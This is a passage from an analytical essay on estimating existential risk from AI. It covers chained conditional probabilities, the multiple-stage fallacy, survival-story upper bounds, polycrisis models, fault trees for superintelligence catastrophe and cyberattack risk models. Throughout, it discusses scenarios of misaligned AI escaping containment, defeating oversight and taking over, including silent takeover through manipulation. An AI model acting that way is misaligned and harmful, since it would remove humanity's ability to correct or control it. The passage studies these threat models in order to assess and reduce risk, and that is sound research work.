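Now suppose the expert's 50% comes from not knowing what kind of world this is. In half of the possible worlds, developers are reckless and each step has a 90% chance. In the other half they are careful and each step has a 10% chance. Taken alone, every step still has a 50% chance, but the probability that all six happen is

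½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%.

This is 17 times the first answer, and almost all of it comes from the reckless worlds. The chain rule gives the same result with the right inputs. The first step has a 50% chance. If it happens, the world is probably a reckless one, and the chance of the second step rises to 82%. The remaining steps have chances of 89.0%, 89.9%, 90.0% and 90.0%, and the product of all six numbers is 26.6%. The error in the first answer came from asking the expert how likely each step was, instead of how likely it was in a world where all the earlier steps had already happened.

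Even an expert who is asked the right question may adjust too little. If the expert moves each estimate only halfway from 50% to the correct conditional probability, the product is about 8%, less than a third of the true value.

The same error affects the survival stories. The strong optimist gives each story a 90% chance, and the pessimist gives each 10%. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should average their conclusions, which gives a 33% chance of destruction. The moderate optimist's 50% for each story is halfway between 90% and 10%, but it gives only a 6.25% chance of destruction. To get 33% from the chain rule, the undecided person would give the four stories chances of 50%, 18%, 11% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier stories failed. The chances fall because each failure is evidence that the pessimist was right.

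Dependence can also work in the opposite direction, with the success of one protection making another less likely to succeed. Cappelen and colleagues describe a scenario in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose, for illustration, that better safety technology raises the chance that oversight works from 10% to 20% but lowers the chance of a ban from 30% to 20%. The chance that both fail rises slightly, from 63% to 64%. An analyst who included the improvement in oversight but left the chance of a ban at 30% would report that the risk had fallen to 56%.

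### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments that make an event look improbable by dividing it into many stages. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes his explanation. His main complaint is that people don't condition each stage's probability on the earlier stages succeeding, or don't update far enough when they do. They also forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. And they are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can push any estimate towards zero. A motivated sceptic can always add another stage, and at 50% a stage, three stages give 12.5% and ten give about 0.1%.

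One of Yudkowsky's examples is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican candidate for president. Trump got through all of them. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged Trump's chances in the later stages by what he believed at the start, instead of asking what he would believe after watching Trump get through the early ones.

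His other example was a post by jefftk about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. jefftk replies that he did use conditional probabilities. His probability that the cryonics company would go out of business, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed. He thought revival was unlikely to be too expensive, because a society that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computing. He had also considered other routes to revival and found none that added much to the probability. He says he was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up. But he accepts that it is hard to fully imagine earlier surprises, and thinks this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously.

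He also defends the method in general. Businesses routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by multiplying the proportions who get through each stage, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the total. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a business can calculate these conditional probabilities from counts of the people who reach each stage, and nobody can count how many civilisations got past Carlsmith's third premise. However, jefftk is right that two bad examples do not show that a method usually fails.

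Carlsmith discusses the same dangers and tries to test for them. He restates his argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones (35%), and deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This version no longer requires strong incentives, so it covers more possible catastrophes and should, if anything, have given a higher figure. He also restates the premises as reasons to expect survival, and again gets about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of his original six premises. A better test would give the six-premise version to one group and the three-premise version to another.

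Short arguments can also mislead, because a single premise can hide several conditions that must all hold. Carlsmith makes this point too. Someone who says there is a 20% chance that "AI takes over" may not have noticed how many conditions that phrase includes.

Psychological research gives some support to this worry. A 1974 text, which the website Farnam Street quotes and credits to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, says that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them happens. The suggested explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the probability of a single event and do not move far enough from it. Six independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 53% chance of all happening, but someone who starts from 90% may guess 75%. So when multiplying the steps gives a lower probability than a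 person's first impression, the first impression may have been too high. These findings concern people who judge a whole chain at once, so they are not evidence about the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, which concerns the total people reach when they estimate the steps separately.

jefftk's own experience suggests that dividing things up can distort a total. In an early version of his cryonics estimate, he listed so many categories of "other" problems that together they had a 75% chance of causing failure. Four categories at 30% each would be enough to do this, and 30% doesn't look extreme for any of them. He noticed the problem and fixed it. He also describes a useful check. A person who gives a 50% chance to war, a 50% chance to war with Russia and a 50% chance to war with China is contradicting themselves, unless they think that any war would be with both.

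Critics usually direct the charge at people who doubt that AI is dangerous, but it applies to any long product of probabilities. The estimate based on survival stories is also a product, so each added story lowers the estimated risk. If the moderate optimist thought of five more ways to survive and gave each a 10% chance, the probability of destruction would fall from 6.25% to 3.7%. Listing alternatives can produce the opposite error, as the title of the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. If there are ten mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the total is 10%. An analyst who is more comfortable giving each route 3% gets a total of 30%.

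One argument against oversight, from Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, is that safety methods rely on fallible parts, such as human supervisors and shutdown switches, and that small risks add up over thousands of years. With an illustrative risk of 0.1% a year, humanity has only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. This figure comes from multiplying 3,000 yearly chances of survival, which treats each year's risk as the same however many safe years have passed. If half of possible worlds have an annual risk of 0.2% and the other half have none, the average risk in the first year is still 0.1%, but the chance of lasting 3,000 years is 50%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a reason to doubt that any world would be permanently safe. As AI systems become more capable, they expect recurring periods in which new dangers appear before safety methods catch up. That may well be right, but the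 conclusion then depends on how often those periods occur and how dangerous they are.

### Lower and upper bounds

Even if the probabilities of the steps are multiplied accurately, the product may not be the probability of catastrophe. If a set of premises guarantees a catastrophe, the catastrophe must be at least as probable as all the premises being true. Carlsmith's premises do guarantee one, since the last states that the outcome is an existential catastrophe. But a catastrophe could also happen if some of the premises were false. Somebody might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore calls his estimate a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. He does not try to cover other kinds of disaster, such as AI systems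 that give too much power to the wrong people.

With survival stories, the inequality is reversed. If AI can destroy humanity only when every story on the list fails, the probability of destruction is at most the probability that they all fail. It may be lower, because humanity might survive in a way that nobody listed.

The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this criticism in a commentary on the survival stories. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned, and some of the misaligned ones completely beyond human control. Humanity survives because any system that tried to take over would have to defeat the others. Dung compares this to why no individual human has wiped out humanity. Nobody is powerful enough alone, and a large group with that aim would struggle to organise. In Dung's example, there is no plateau, alignment has not succeeded, and nobody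 can detect and disable the systems that have escaped control.

Cappelen and colleagues had mentioned this possibility and classed it as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that the classification makes no difference to the estimate. If people do not think about such a world when they estimate the probability of oversight, their estimate will be too low, even if the definition of oversight includes it. For the same reason, adding a fifth story called "anything else" does not help. The list would then be complete by definition, but nobody could estimate the fifth story's probability without some idea of what it contained.

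Dung recommends using both methods. Arguments for catastrophe give a lower bound, and adding further routes to catastrophe raises it, as long as each new probability is conditional on the earlier routes not occurring. For example, a 5% chance of takeover by misaligned AI and a 3% chance of deliberate misuse if there is no takeover give a lower bound of 7.85%. Survival stories give an upper bound, which falls as people think of more stories. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

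This is a good test of one person's beliefs. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10% could not also accept the moderate optimist's 6.25%, because a catastrophe before 2070 also falls within the next few thousand years. They would have to change one of the estimates, unless they thought that disempowered humans might keep enough personal freedom not to count as destroyed. However, Carlsmith's original 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% do not give a range for the risk, because they cover different events and periods, and the second belongs to an invented character.

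If people update too little on earlier steps, both products will be too small. Carlsmith's result remains a lower bound, because the missing routes also make it too small. The survival stories are meant to give an upper bound, but that bound may fall below the true risk. The undecided person described earlier, who wrote down 50% for each story, would have reported an upper bound of 6.25% on a risk of 33%.

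The list of survival stories also omits some dangers. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI race might lead the United States and China into nuclear war before anyone builds a powerful AI. The product of the stories' failure probabilities therefore limits only the risk from extremely powerful AI systems, and the total risk from AI development could be higher.

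### The party guest

Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point in principle. They are happy to include a world of many competing AI systems as a fifth story, and they agree that their method gives an upper bound. But they doubt that the bound is far too high, and they defend it with an analogy. Suppose you have invited a friend to a party and want to know how likely he is to come. You list the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimate how likely each is. He might stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising, so your estimate is fairly reliable. Similarly, they think their stories cover most of the main ways humanity might survive.

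The analogy works because the friend will probably come. If the three reasons for not coming have illustrative chances of 5%, 10% and 5%, he has an 81% chance of attending. If one absence in 20 has an unlisted cause, the true figure is 80%, so leaving out such causes makes little difference.

Under the same assumption for AI, one in 20 of the possible futures in which humanity survives is missing from the list. The pessimist's probability of destruction falls only from 66% to 64%, so the reply succeeds. But the moderate optimist's falls from 6.25% to 1.3%, because humanity survives in most of the possible futures, and even a small proportion of those can be nearly as large as the whole estimated risk. A list that covers 95% of the ways to survive can therefore still overestimate the risk almost fivefold.

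If humanity has a chance *q* of surviving after every listed story has failed, the true risk is (1 − *q*) times the estimate. The estimate is therefore more than twice the true risk only if *q* is above 50%. Humanity would then probably survive even though extremely powerful AI systems existed, had dangerous goals and were beyond human control. That seems optimistic, so Cappelen and colleagues have a better defence here than the one they gave. But for the moderate optimist, their claim that the risk is at least 5% fails if *q* is above 20%, and Dung's world of rival AI systems might be enough to raise *q* that far.

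People also know from experience why guests miss parties, but nobody has seen a civilisation survive the arrival of superhuman AI. It is therefore much harder to tell whether a list of ways to survive it is nearly complete.

### Checking a multiplied estimate

These questions catch most of the mistakes described above:

1. What exactly is the event, and by what date? Two estimates can be combined only if they agree on both.
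2. Is each probability conditional on all the earlier steps? If the estimator would give the same numbers with the steps in any order, the answer is probably no.
3. Could one hidden cause make several steps likely or unlikely together? If so, calculate the product separately for each state of that cause, then take the average, weighted by how likely each state is.
4. Could one step make a later one less likely, as when an early accident leads to a ban?
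5. Do the steps guarantee the outcome, or does the outcome require all the steps? The product is a lower bound in the first case and an upper bound in the second. If neither is true, it is not a bound at all.
6. Which routes are missing, and how likely is the outcome without the listed ones?
7. Does the total change when the estimator merges some steps, splits others or describes them in terms of survival?
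8. Who chose the number of steps, and did they want a high answer or a low one?
9. How far does the total move if every step moves by ten percentage points? If it crosses the threshold for a decision, the decision should not depend on that total alone.

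## Building one model with all the factors

The main reason to build an integrated model is that several harms might together be catastrophic even if people could cope with each one alone. If so, an estimate based on a single route to disaster can leave out most of the danger, however carefully it accounts for the dependence between steps.

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes the argument in three steps. First, AI will cause several kinds of harm. Bales discusses seven: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, unemployment or lower wages, and the concentration of wealth and power. Second, these harms will interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Third, the combined damage will be enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He starts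 by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions, so the argument doesn't depend on a sudden takeover.

The second step depends on some harms weakening society's ability to deal with others, a mechanism that could link almost any pair of harms. Inequality can cause unrest and weaken the state. Frequent emergencies use up money and staff, as COVID did in Britain's health service. Rich people who can buy their way out of trouble have less reason to fix it. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what is going wrong.

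Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a similar process accumulative. Most writing on existential risk from AI is about a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In the accumulative version, a long series of smaller disruptions wears down economic, political and military systems until a further shock, which may be modest, causes a collapse that society cannot recover from. Her main example is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and violations of rights build up at the same time.

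These arguments are about what could happen. Kasirzadeh leaves probabilities and the location of the critical thresholds to other work. Bales claims only that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse. He accepts that other interactions could help, as when a dramatic accident leads to careful regulation that reduces other harms. Leaving such cases out is reasonable when describing a threat, but an estimate of its probability has to include them.

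### What separate models miss

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, divides catastrophic AI risk into six risks: CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each has its own pathway from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is an AI model that could help someone make one, the event is the release of a dangerous agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin also labels each risk along seven dimensions. One of these is whether the risk's causes form a straight line or involve feedback and cascades, and Chin labels CBRN risk "linear".

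Separate pathways make it easier to see where a particular safeguard would help. However, some of the interactions Bales describes cross between pathways. For example, he suggests that cyberattacks could make it harder to control the knowledge needed to build weapons that AI has helped design. Someone estimating the weapons risk must then make an assumption about cyber security, which belongs to a different pathway.

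An illustrative example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI might cause two harms, A and B, each with a 50% chance of happening, independently of the other. Either harm alone leads to catastrophe 1% of the time, but both together lead to it 30% of the time. An analyst who models A and assumes that B is absent gets 0.5 × 1% = 0.5%. A second analyst, who models B and assumes that A is absent, also gets 0.5%, so their estimates add up to 1%. A joint model covers all four combinations, which are equally likely:

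¼ × 0% + ¼ × 1% + ¼ × 1% + ¼ × 30% = 8%.

The separate models are even more misleading about prevention. They imply that eliminating A would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, but in the joint model it would reduce the risk by fifteen times as much, from 8% to 0.5%.

Interactions can also make the separate estimates too high. If A were an accident that led to strict regulation, both harms together might cause a catastrophe only 0.2% of the time. The joint model would then give 0.55%, about half of what the separate models give.

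Analysts could get the right answer without an integrated model by adding a third simple model for the case in which both harms happen. It would contribute ¼ × 30% = 7.5%, and the other two would contribute 0.25% each once adjusted for the chance that the other harm is absent. This works well for two harms because it takes only one extra model, but Bales's seven harms form 21 pairs and 120 combinations of two or more. Building 120 simple models is impractical, so the analyst has to guess which combinations matter or find a structure that covers them all.

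### Choosing factors and links

Three models are examples of such a structure. All three take their factors from published arguments about AI risk, but they connect the factors differently.

| Model | Structure | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* | A tree of causes, with possible interventions attached | True or false for each event | The combinations of events that lead to catastrophe |
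| *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* | A map of disputed questions and how they affect one another | Probabilities or other estimates, if the user has them | A guide to the disagreements, for exploration and planning |
| Martin, Chrisman and Englander's model | Carlsmith's six premises, alongside outside-view arguments | Six probabilities, and weights for each source of opinion | A probability of catastrophe and its spread |

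The first, by Barrett and Baum, is a fault tree combined with an influence diagram. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards, showing at each level which events would produce the one above. All of the events must happen if they meet at an AND gate, but any one is enough if they meet at an OR gate. An influence diagram is a Bayesian network that also includes decisions people can make.

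At the top of the tree is a catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence. It requires six conditions:

- It is possible for an AI system to become superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself.
- Somebody builds a "seed AI" that can start this process.
- Measures to contain it fail.
- People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on its unsafe goals.

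Lower levels divide these conditions further. The seed AI could have a new design, be a simulation of a human brain, or be something else. Simulating a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital description, and running the simulation. A regulator could therefore block that route by stopping any one of these steps, but preventing seed AI altogether would require blocking every route.

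Barrett and Baum attach five kinds of intervention to the tree, including boards that review risky research and restrictions that confine an AI. Each link between an intervention and an event can have a different strength. A review board might work well on a large, dedicated project but poorly on an AI that emerges from existing computer networks. The model includes three approaches to making goals safe, each of which can fail in five ways, either before or during self-improvement. Encouraging safety research therefore has 30 links, and somebody would have to estimate the strength of each.

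The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) has a wider scope. It builds on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of some of the main disagreements about AI risk, adding an extensive literature review and discussions with experts. The model begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers the routes to highly capable systems and how quickly their abilities might grow. Another part is about whether training could produce a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues an objective of its own. The last parts cover how safety research might help and how people might lose control. Davidmanheim, Englander and colleagues present each part in a series of forum posts, with a separate post on the problem of obtaining numbers from experts.

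Martin and colleagues worked on the same project but started with only Carlsmith's argument and added to it. Their model therefore covers fewer causes than the full MTAIR map, but it produces a numerical estimate.

### When the structure is uncertain

A single wrong gate can make a fault tree wrong. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but they then explain this as meaning that the AI becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If, for illustration, each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, containment has a 75% chance of failing under the first version and a 25% chance under the second. They seem to have intended the second, since either safeguard would be enough if it worked.

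Elsewhere they are unsure which gate to use, and mark two of them "AND/OR?". One gate joins four safety measures that people might build into the seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that remain stable as the system improves itself. Any one of these measures might be enough, or all four might be necessary, since safe goals are of little use if they later change. The other gate joins this group to the measures people might take while the AI is improving itself.

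Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four built-in measures has a 50% chance of failing, as do the later measures taken together, and that these failures are independent. If any one success is enough, the chance of unsafe goals is (½)⁵, or about 3%. If every measure has to work, it is 1 − (½)⁵, or about 97%. Better estimates of the individual probabilities would do little to narrow this range.

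Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates its own probability. This is sensible, and it shows readers that experts disagree about how safety works as well as how likely it is. If the builders chose one gate without saying so, the model would look more precise but be less informative. Still, the approach accounts only for the doubts the builders thought of. The tree covers only catastrophes caused by a self-improving superintelligence, so no choice of gates would make it include Kasirzadeh's gradual collapse.

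### Putting in numbers and passing them through

Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree because many of the values were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Martin and colleagues used estimates from the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. They fitted a probability distribution to the reviewers' answers for each premise, then used Monte Carlo simulation to carry the spread of those answers through to the result.

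The median reviewer's estimate implied a 9.15% chance of catastrophe, but half the results in the simulated distribution were below 1%, and a tenth were above 15%. Part of this gap probably arises because the simulation drew a value for each premise independently, as if a reviewer's answer to one question were unrelated to their answers to the others. Six independent draws will usually include at least one low value, which is enough to make the product small. If the same reviewers tended to give high answers to every question, the median would be much closer to 9%.

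This can falsely suggest that being less certain makes the world safer. Starting from Carlsmith's 5% estimate, Martin and colleagues increased the uncertainty about each premise, and the median fell to about 0.75%. To see why, suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each has a chance of either 90% or 10%, with both values equally likely. If the two chances are independent, their product is 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 1% a quarter of the time. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if each step had a 50% chance.

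The mean is the right figure for deciding how much to spend on safety, so the fall in the median is not reassuring. That fall also depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. If humanity survives only when six things all go right, adding uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival, and the world appears more dangerous.

The mean itself is reliable only if the values really are independent. In general, the mean of a product is

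E[*xy*] = E[*x*] × E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*),

where cov(*x*, *y*), the covariance, measures how far the two values rise and fall together. Steps that share a cause, like those in the reckless and careful worlds described earlier, have a positive covariance, so multiplying their means gives too low a figure. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the covariances between Carlsmith's premises are probably not zero, but their model has no place to enter them. Moving from six simple numbers to six distributions therefore did not correct the most important simplification in the original product.

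### Finding what drives the result

Once each factor has a number, analysts can ask which factors matter most. In a product, halving any factor halves the result, so a factor's importance depends on how far it could plausibly change. Raising Carlsmith's last premise from 95% to 100% would increase his total by only about 5%, whereas raising either of his 40% premises to 100% would multiply it by 2.5. Nearly all the reviewers accepted the last premise, that a takeover by misaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe, but their estimates of whether dangerous systems would be feasible in time were spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%. Better forecasts of AI development would therefore reduce their disagreement more than further debate about the last premise.

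Interactions make this harder because the usual method is to change one input at a time and leave the rest alone. In the example of harms A and B, an analyst who started from a world with neither harm would find that adding either one alone raises the risk to 1%, so both would look minor. An analyst who started from a world in which B was certain would find that adding A raises the risk from 1% to 30%. Analysts can miss an interaction in an integrated model unless they also vary the inputs in pairs or larger groups.

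### The cost of each extra factor

In a Bayesian network, a yes-or-no factor needs a probability for every combination of its causes. With 5 yes-or-no causes, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and with 10 there are 1,024. At one minute each, an expert would need about 17 hours to fill in the larger table. Many of the entries would be for situations nobody had thought about, such as mass unemployment and severe disinformation without cyberattacks, accidents or surveillance. Jackson and colleagues list the growth of these tables as a limitation in their discussion of a Bayesian network for AI-enabled cyberattacks.

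Modellers can reduce the work by adding intermediate factors. If 10 causes fall into two groups of 5, and each group affects the outcome only through a single yes-or-no factor, the modeller needs two tables of 32 entries and one of 4. That makes 68 probabilities instead of 1,024. Society's capacity to respond is a natural factor of this kind, since many of the harms Bales describes do their damage by weakening it. The saving depends on assuming that the details within each group make no further difference. If disinformation and cyberattacks are in different groups, the model cannot represent a special danger from that pair.

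A common shortcut called noisy-OR goes further and needs only one number per cause. It assumes that each cause has its own independent chance of producing the outcome. If harms A and B each lead to catastrophe 1% of the time, the risk from both together would be calculated as 1 − 0.99², or about 2%, instead of 30%. The total would be about 1%, the same as from the two separate models, so the joint model would leave out the interaction it was supposed to capture.

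The parameters may also be correlated, and the number of possible pairwise correlations rises roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that 5 parameters form 10 pairs and 10 form 45. Carlsmith's six premises form 15. Jackson and colleagues also report that most current models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

Some of this labour might be automated. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* describes a project to do this for models like MTAIR's, using Bayesian networks. Automation could make a large diagram much less work to draw and update. It would help less with the tables, which are hard to fill in mainly because there is little evidence about unfamiliar combinations of events.

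### Feedback loops

Many of the interactions in the accumulative hypothesis are circular. In Kasirzadeh's example, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Bales gives a longer example, in which disinformation damages the economy, unemployment alienates people, and alienated people become more susceptible to disinformation.

A standard Bayesian network cannot represent these loops directly, because its arrows must never lead back to where they started. The modeller can avoid the loops by giving each factor a separate copy for each period. Surveillance this year then affects resistance this year, which affects surveillance next year, and no arrow points back in time. But 10 factors followed over 20 years become 200 variables, and the modeller needs to know how each factor changes from year to year.

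Cutting the loop instead can produce a large error. Suppose that each additional unit of surveillance provokes enough resistance to bring about another *k* units. A single extra unit then eventually leads to

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

units in total, as long as *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 0.5, the total is 2. If *k* is 0.9, the total is 10, but a network that follows the loop only once would give 1.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the growth never stops by itself. Bales makes the same point in words when he says that loops are especially worrying if their effect fades slowly or not at all.

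The dispute over whether society would absorb a series of shocks or collapse could therefore depend entirely on whether one number is slightly above or below 1. A single equation can represent this well, while a standard network with 150 objects would have to be extended to do so, which shows that including more factors does not necessarily mean handling their interactions better.

### Can rival views share one structure?

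Builders of integrated models also hope to improve debate. The MTAIR report aims to bring scattered arguments together coherently so that people can discuss them more productively. Martin and colleagues think a model can turn a clash between advocates into a discussion of particular assumptions, and they cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off California. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and public agencies had been deadlocked for decades. After analysts introduced a model, 20 of the 22 organisations involved agreed on the same plan, and the state made it law.

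This is encouraging, but it is one success, reported by people who favour the method. The organisations were also discussing platforms they could inspect and a limited set of options for removing them. They could estimate the effects without first having to agree on a definition of an oil platform.

A workshop on Martin and colleagues' model gives more direct but mixed evidence. Participants found hidden assumptions. Carlsmith's third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, covers very different situations, including some where careful developers have already built safe systems that can help with defence and others where every advanced system is misaligned. Anyone estimating the next premise has to average over these possibilities, and several participants wanted to split the third premise in two. Participants also found that the premise requiring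 more than $1 trillion of damage did not suit a silent takeover through manipulation and economic pressure. A careful reader could have noticed these problems in Carlsmith's report, but having to supply a number for each premise makes them harder to overlook.

The same workshop found that people were using different concepts. Some forecasts are about systems that can match people on a wide range of tasks, others are about systems that transform the economy, and Carlsmith's argument is about systems that can plan and seek power. Researchers disagree about which will come first. A model that uses a forecast for the wrong kind of system will give a wrong answer with no sign of an error. For example, if there is an 80% chance of systems that match people by 2070 but only a 40% chance of Carlsmith's kind, using the wrong forecast doubles the final estimate.

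Even the outcome can be defined differently. Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of their model, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count the permanent loss of human influence as one of three existential outcomes, alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. If both sides entered a probability for "catastrophe" in a shared model, the two numbers would refer to different events.

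Sienicki and Sienicki accept that the pathways to these outcomes can interact, but deny that this justifies combining them in one universal equation. Their example is a formula that multiplies an AI system's capability, autonomy and access to the outside world. It would understate the danger of people deliberately misusing a system with very little autonomy, because the low value for autonomy would reduce the whole product. This is a good objection to a single formula. A network can avoid the problem by giving misuse and loss of control separate branches, though each branch then needs its own factors and numbers.

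Martin and colleagues say that arguments about AI risk often rely on incompatible concepts, and they doubt that anyone can deeply integrate outside-view arguments with a detailed causal account. They therefore treat the rival views as competing experts and take a weighted average of their estimates. With illustrative estimates of 5% from the causal account and 1% from the outside view, weights of three to one in favour of the causal account give 4%. Equal weights, which the workshop participants preferred, give 3%. This is a reasonable way to form an overall opinion, but it does not integrate the arguments, because nothing in one affects the other. The model's users also still have to choose the weights.

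Rival arguments can share more of a model's structure when they have a factor in common. Bales argues that an AI takeover would be more likely to succeed in a society weakened by a polycrisis, since people would be slower to recognise the danger and agree on a response. Suppose an attempted takeover has a 10% chance of success against a healthy society and a 40% chance against a weakened one, and society has a 30% chance of being weakened. The overall chance of success is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%, almost double the 10% from a model that assumes a healthy society. The two sides could both use this structure while disagreeing about the goals AI systems will have and how gradual change will be, as long as they meant the same thing by a weakened society.

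## Separate scenarios or one network: estimating the risk of AI-enabled cyber attacks

Cyber crime is a good problem for comparing separate models with an integrated one, because attacks happen every day and some leave records. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine separate models, each covering one kind of attack. A month later, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) proposed a Bayesian network that would represent AI capabilities, attackers and defenders together. Their workshop paper, which drew on a meeting of 22 experts, compares the two approaches. People from both projects helped write it, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

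### Nine kinds of attack

The nine models follow a method that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out in full. It has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider range of risks.
2. Break each scenario into factors that multiply to give the expected harm.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose a measurable indicator of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
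5. Ask experts how each factor would change as that score rises.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its attacker, its target and its method. The attackers range from an amateur with up to $1,000, who alters the payment details on a company's invoices, to the top cyber unit of a leading state, which steals missile designs. Within each of two pairs, the scenarios differ mainly in the size of the target, so that comparing them can show whether AI helps the same attackers take on bigger victims. One pair covers ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and the other covers sabotage of electricity companies.

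In each scenario, the expected harm per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 50%, the harm per success by 10%, and the chance of success from 5% to 8%, the total more than triples to about $158 million, even though no single factor doubles.

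The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities that its steps succeed. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave, lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and copying data out. Each model includes the tactics its attack requires, and the attack succeeds only if all of them do. Some tactics are divided into techniques. An attacker might need all of the techniques, might need only one and be able to try each in turn, or might need one but have to choose which to try.

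The indicators are two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies paid people to find. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks by difficulty and described an AI by the hardest task it could solve. They calculated the risk for the best systems of October 2025, which solved about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and for a future system that could solve every task in both.

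### Ransomware against a small firm

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The group breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands around $100,000.

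This model has ten factors, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each, which makes 50 combinations. The method asks for 200 numbers in total, four for each combination: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. To reduce the work, Murray and colleagues did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part.

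For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which has both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound because the risk model multiplies the factors, so if two quantities are each 70% too low, their product is 91% too low. In some cases, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times the simulated ones.

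The human answers also had problems. One expert apparently overlooked a factor's baseline value without AI and estimated its value with AI at a third of that. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. An expert who expects high values for every factor therefore produces some very high totals. This improves on the simulation of Carlsmith's premises, which drew each premise separately and so did not keep each reviewer's answers together.

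### What AI added to the risk

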